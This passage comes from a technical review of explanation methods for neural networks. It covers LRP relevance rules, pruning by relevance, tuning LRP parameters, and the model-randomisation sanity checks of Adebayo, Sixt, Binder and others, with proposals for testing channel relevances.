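Recomputing relevance helped on the two VGG networks and slightly hurt on the ResNets. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found a clearer benefit from recomputing when removing a quarter of a language model's layers, using scores based on accuracy instead of LRP.

The cascade probably explains only part of the lost accuracy. In two VGG-16 runs, the weakest class's accuracy collapsed about as badly with a ranking fixed from the start, which can't change as a class weakens. The cascade should also depend on how the backward pass starts. If it starts with a relevance of 1 for every class, as in the original method of Yeom and colleagues, conservation largely prevents a weak class from losing relevance overall. Comparing this with starting from the class score would show how much the weaker signal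 contributes.

Accuracy control also makes pruning a weaker test of relevance, because direct measurements can override the ranking. When Yasui and colleagues added the same control to pruning by weight size on VGG-16, that method's score rose from 0.429 to 0.812. Pruning by relevance still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 0.320 to 0.052.

### When the test chooses the rule

Researchers have also tuned LRP for heatmaps. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) searched for parameters using measures of faithfulness, robustness, simplicity and other properties. They note that some of these measures have contradictory aims, so the best setting depends on which one the search uses.

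In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm instead of searching a fixed grid. The algorithm draws sets of parameters at random, scores the resulting heatmaps, and shifts later draws towards the settings that scored best. They tuned α or ε separately for each layer of VGG-16 on 64 images, using three measures: faithfulness, sparseness (how concentrated a heatmap is) and sensitivity to small changes in the image. They then evaluated the tuned rules with the same measures.

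The tuned αβ rule beat untuned LRP-0 on sparseness (0.67 against 0.49), sensitivity (0.27 against 1.16, where lower is better) and faithfulness. The faithfulness results are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report 1.46 for the tuned rule. They did not ablate channels, so the study doesn't show whether tuning improves channel relevance.

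The search target also changed the heatmaps, even though the network was the same. Tuning for sparseness produced maps that traced the outlines of objects, while tuning for faithfulness highlighted broader regions. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the outlines may reveal how the network recognises objects.

If a search chooses a rule because it does well on a test, that result is no longer independent evidence that the rule is faithful, partly because the rule may have scored well by luck. Suppose 20 sets of rules prune equally well, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 0.019 too high. That is more than the 0.01 by which Hatefi and colleagues' best rules beat the "faithful" composite on the two ResNets. Testing the chosen rules on new images and classes would remove this bias.

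If a tuned rule prunes well on new images, its scores are useful for pruning, but they may still be wrong about the effect of removing one channel or about which channels support a class. Checking this requires a different kind of test. LRP-ε already has some support of this kind from its deletion scores in the L-CRP experiments, which Dreyer and colleagues published before the pruning search, but the mixed rules for ViT-B-16 have none. A good first test would be to ablate single neurons in a transformer that the search did not use.

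## Randomising the model's weights

The model-randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks how much the explanation changes. If it hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Nobody seems to have published such a test for channel relevances. The evidence comes from heatmaps, where the test started a long dispute about LRP. Only parts of that dispute apply to channels.

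### The original test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) because researchers often judged heatmap methods by how convincing the pictures looked. They showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like those of some popular methods.

Their test has two versions. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works downwards until the whole network is random, with a new heatmap after each step. The single-layer version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights everywhere else. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps using several measures of similarity:

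- Spearman correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. They computed it once with signed values and once with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.
- A correlation between histograms of gradients compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Randomising Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps changed the gradient and GradCAM maps but not the Guided Backpropagation maps, however much of the network was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that this was partly due to a bug, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. With their own code, though, these maps still hardly changed when the weights in the later layers were randomised.

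For Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high and the outline of the bird in the example photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input image, which doesn't change when the weights are randomised.

Another variant randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, even though the network trained on shuffled labels had not learned to recognise digits.

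### Why LRP-z+ loses information about later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested more methods and found that LRP-z+ and several related rules are also insensitive to much of what happens in the later layers. They attribute this to a property of matrix products.

At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose column $j$ contains the shares of unit $j$'s relevance that go to each of its inputs. Under LRP-z+, the shares are non-negative and each column sums to one, so the result for a positive class score is a weighted average of the columns. The next layer averages these averages, which brings the possible results closer together.

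Suppose every layer has two units. The first always passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows how a relevance of 1 spreads down through the layers when it starts entirely on one unit.

| Layers passed | Started on the first unit | Started on the second unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
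| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

After ten layers, the gap is about 0.000006, and it's practically impossible to tell where the relevance started. In general, the product of the matrices approaches the form

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \approx c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T},$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. Multiplying this product by any starting vector gives a multiple of $c$. The layers near the input determine $c$, so the later layers can change only the scale and sign of the explanation. Sixt and colleagues prove the convergence under mild conditions, which dense layers meet. In convolutional layers it is slower, because distant positions don't share inputs.

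LRP-0 avoids this convergence because its shares can be negative. If the first unit passes on 200% and −100%, and the second −100% and 200%, each unit's shares still add up to 100%, but the gap between the two results triples at every layer. DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input, also avoids convergence, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. A few negative shares don't always prevent convergence, and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but large values of α and β also make the heatmaps noisy. The theorem doesn't cover LRP-γ, which keeps part of each negative contribution.

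To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues used 200 images and replaced the relevance at the top of the network with two random vectors. They then compared the resulting vectors further down by cosine similarity, where 1 means that both point in the same direction. All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, though convergence was in some cases weaker for α = 5. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP-z+ heatmaps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical.

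This experiment is relevant to channels because, in convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each position, using the vector of all the channels' relevances there. The way LRP-z+ divides a position's relevance among the channels therefore hardly depends on the class in layers far below the output. A channel's total score can still depend on the class, because relevance may go to different positions for different classes.

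Composites solve only part of the problem. With LRP-0 in VGG-16's dense layers and an αβ rule in its convolutional layers, the heatmaps changed under randomisation, but the dense layers mostly affected how bright each region was, not which details stood out within it. In ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composite did not prevent the convergence.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another interpretation, in which such heatmaps show the input information that the network used rather than scores for the inputs. This might justify using a heatmap, but not reading a channel's relevance as a share of the class score.

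### Confounding by the task

A trained network and a random one may produce similar heatmaps because the correct heatmap is similar for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network therefore responds to the digit, and a trained network should too. The similarity is then little evidence for or against the heatmap method.

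They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of training with the effect of the images. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a network with random weights.

For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only one of the two determined the label. In the example maps for all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation differed clearly between the trained and random networks. For the digits with shapes and the paired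 photographs, it also highlighted the object that determined the label.

These results are consistent with the matrix argument of Sixt and colleagues, because training changes the early layers as well as the late ones, and a method that ignores late layers can still react to the early ones. Yona and Greenfeld refute the stronger conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They also doubt that the test is very useful for choosing between methods, since both methods they examined pass it on suitable tasks.

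### What survives in a random network

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) start from a conflict between the randomisation test and a test that blurs parts of the image. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each image with blurred patches, one after another. The class probability fell considerably faster when they blurred the regions ranked as most relevant by Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants than when they used the rankings from the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test roughly reversed this order.

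A more recent comparison in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Zimmermann and Loho removed up to 5% of the pixels in order of relevance and measured the area over the resulting curve, where higher is better. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.281 on VGG-16 and 0.212 on ResNet-18, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.262 and 0.167. The comparison somewhat favours Guided Backpropagation, because they used validation images to choose the layer for its maps. For channels, Guided Backpropagation also came close to LRP-ε in the PCX deletion test on VGG-16.

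Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. The simpler one is that the test favours noisy heatmaps. SSIM depends on the covariance between two heatmaps. If the maps are independent noise, their covariance is zero and their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result, so a method that returned random numbers would do very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they get some of this advantage. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness.

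The other reason is that a random network still has a lot in common with the trained one. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers detect the same features as before, and strongly active features tend to remain influential. Suppose that $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones feed one unit through random, normally distributed weights with mean zero, and that every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total is at least as large is at most

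$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

With $K = 10$, this is 3.2% for equally large groups, and only about 10% even if there are ten times as many weak activations as strong ones. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues left VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. In the LRP heatmaps, the outline of a fish was still relevant and the surface of a lake still irrelevant.

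Shortcut connections preserve even more of the original signal. Randomising a single convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP heatmap changed little, as a faithful explanation should when the scores are largely preserved.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations must depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much randomisation changes their explanations. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation changes the explanations at all.

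### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their group overlaps with Binder and colleagues' group.

Their Smooth version averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected LRP-z+ or Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradient-based methods. The change was modest, with the largest difference in SSIM between methods falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

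Their Efficient version doesn't compare the heatmaps directly. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat e$ is the explanation of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the relevance values. With this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. No method was best across the networks and datasets, and in some settings LRP-ε, GradCAM and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) ranked slightly below an explanation made of random numbers. A test that can put LRP-ε below random numbers is no basis for choosing an LRP rule.

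Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each version behaved under small and large disturbances. For a group of methods that included LRP-z+ and Input×Gradient, the reliability of the Efficient version was 0.740 on a small digit classifier, compared with 0.600 for the original test. On VGG-16, the values were 0.651 and 0.650, respectively. Every method they examined changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all pass the binary test.

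Researchers were still using the test in 2026, with varying attention to these criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies cascading randomisation to heatmaps for 565 images and omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. Its remaining measures include the rank correlation of absolute values, which has the same problem with noise as SSIM and also ignores changes of sign.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, shows that cosine similarity can be misleading. After full randomisation, the model's built-in explanation still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the most relevant 10% of image patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Vectors without negative entries have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. This would affect a channel test too,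 because LRP-z+ scores for a positive class score are never negative.

### Which layers to randomise for channels

For channel relevances, the useful version of the test randomises only the layers above a channel, which destroys the network's learned use of the channel without changing what it detects. A ranking by activation stays the same because the activations don't change. It therefore always fails this test, as it should, since it contains no information about how the network uses a channel.

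Randomising the layers below is much less useful. If channel 7 responded to fur in the trained network, after randomisation it responds to an arbitrary pattern, and comparing its old relevance with its new one makes little sense. Activation rankings would change and so appear to pass the test, while a faithful relevance score might not change much. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, relevance under LRP-0 is the channel's average activation times its class weight. Randomising the lower layers doesn't change the class weights, so channels with large weights would still tend to rank high, and that would be correct for the new network.

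The label variant has the same problem, since a network trained on shuffled labels learns different channels. Two of the repairs proposed for heatmaps, randomising from the bottom up and randomising the whole network, also have this problem, because changing the weights changes what the channels mean, though not what the pixels mean.

### What each rule should do

No experiment has measured how channel relevances respond when the layers above them become random, but probability theory allows some predictions. A channel's relevance at one position is its activation times a factor that depends on the layers above:

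$$R_c = a_c\, m_c.$$

Randomising those layers changes only $m_c$ and leaves $a_c$ alone. Let $w_{cj}$ be the weight from channel $c$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. Under LRP-z+, with ReLU activations, the factor is

$$m_c = \sum_j w_{cj}^+\, \frac{R_j}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}.$$

The fraction is the same for every channel, so the factors differ between channels only because of the weights $w_{cj}^+$. None of the terms is negative if the class score is positive. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the standard deviation of $w_{cj}^+$ is $\sqrt{\pi - 1} \approx 1.46$ times its mean. Averaging over many units reduces this variation. If $J$ units count equally, the relative spread of the factor between channels is roughly

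$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi - 1}{J}},$$

which is 46% for 10 units, 15% for 100 and 4.6% for 1,000. In a wide network, the factor is thus nearly the same for every channel, and the LRP-z+ ranking falls back to the activation ranking.

Under LRP-0, the factor is the gradient, $m_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient at unit $j$'s input. Positive and negative terms in this sum cancel, so averaging doesn't bring the factors closer to a common value. Each channel is as likely to receive negative relevance as positive.

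The table illustrates the difference for two channels, one more active than the other. It gives the approximate probability that the more active channel also receives more relevance, assuming 1,000 units in the layer above and normally distributed gradients.

| Ratio of the activations | LRP-z+ | LRP-0, signed | LRP-0, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 93% | 50% | 53% |
| 1.5 | over 99.9% | 50% | 63% |
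| 2 | over 99.9% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 94% |

Under LRP-0, the signed order should become random, while the absolute order should still depend partly on the activations. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern for Input×Gradient heatmaps, where the image plays the role of the activation.

The prediction for LRP-z+ holds only if there are many units above the channel. In the last layer of a ResNet, only one weight connects each channel to the class, so there is no averaging over weights. About half the channels would get a relevance of zero after randomisation, and the ranking would change a great deal. The behaviour of a composite also depends on the layer. In VGG-16, a composite can use LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-z+ in the convolutional ones. Its scores for the last convolutional layer then come from LRP-ε alone, so they should behave like those of LRP-0. Only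 in the layers below can the scores begin to fall back towards activation.

### How to read the result

If LRP-z+ relevance becomes a copy of activation in the random network, the test compares the original relevance ranking with the activation ranking. A high similarity would then show that these two rankings were already alike in the trained network, which could be checked without randomising anything. It wouldn't show that LRP-z+ ignores the trained weights.

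In the deletion tests of Dreyer and colleagues, LRP-z+ scored 20% to 50% higher than activation on the four segmentation and detection models, which suggests that the two rankings differ in practice. But location might account for part of that advantage, because LRP-z+ assigns most of the relevance to positions on or near the detected object. Even if it divided the relevance at each position among the channels purely by activation, its ranking would be better than one based on activation over the whole photograph.

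A suitable baseline would keep the location and remove everything else that relevance might add. If $R_p$ is the total relevance at position $p$, it would score each channel by

$$B_c = \sum_p R_p\, \frac{a_{(p,c)}}{\sum_k a_{(p,k)}}.$$

If LRP-z+ did no better than this in a deletion test, its advantage over activation would come from information about where the object is rather than how the network uses each channel.

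A channel-level test must also account for the sign of the class score, which is often negative in a random network. When the score is negative, LRP-z+ gives every channel zero or negative relevance, and the ranking reverses. Sixt and colleagues saw such reversals in heatmaps and also compared the inverted maps. Without a similar precaution, the average rank correlation over many random networks could be near zero, and LRP-z+ would seem to pass the test. Starting every backward pass with a relevance of 1 avoids this.

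The most informative version of this test would randomise the upper layers, ablate each channel in the new network to measure its real effect, and compare the change in that effect with the change in the channel's relevance. A faithful score should change as much as the effect does, and no more. This would answer the main criticism by Binder and colleagues, because the test would no longer penalise relevance for staying the same when the network's behaviour stays the same.

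LRP-z+ should do badly in that version. To first order, ablating channels in a random network has effects with random signs, like the LRP-0 scores, while LRP-z+ would rank the channels by activation. LRP-z+ could still be accurate in a trained network, where strongly active channels may support the predicted class more consistently. Randomising the upper layers one by one, and repeating the ablations each time, would show where the two rules begin to differ.
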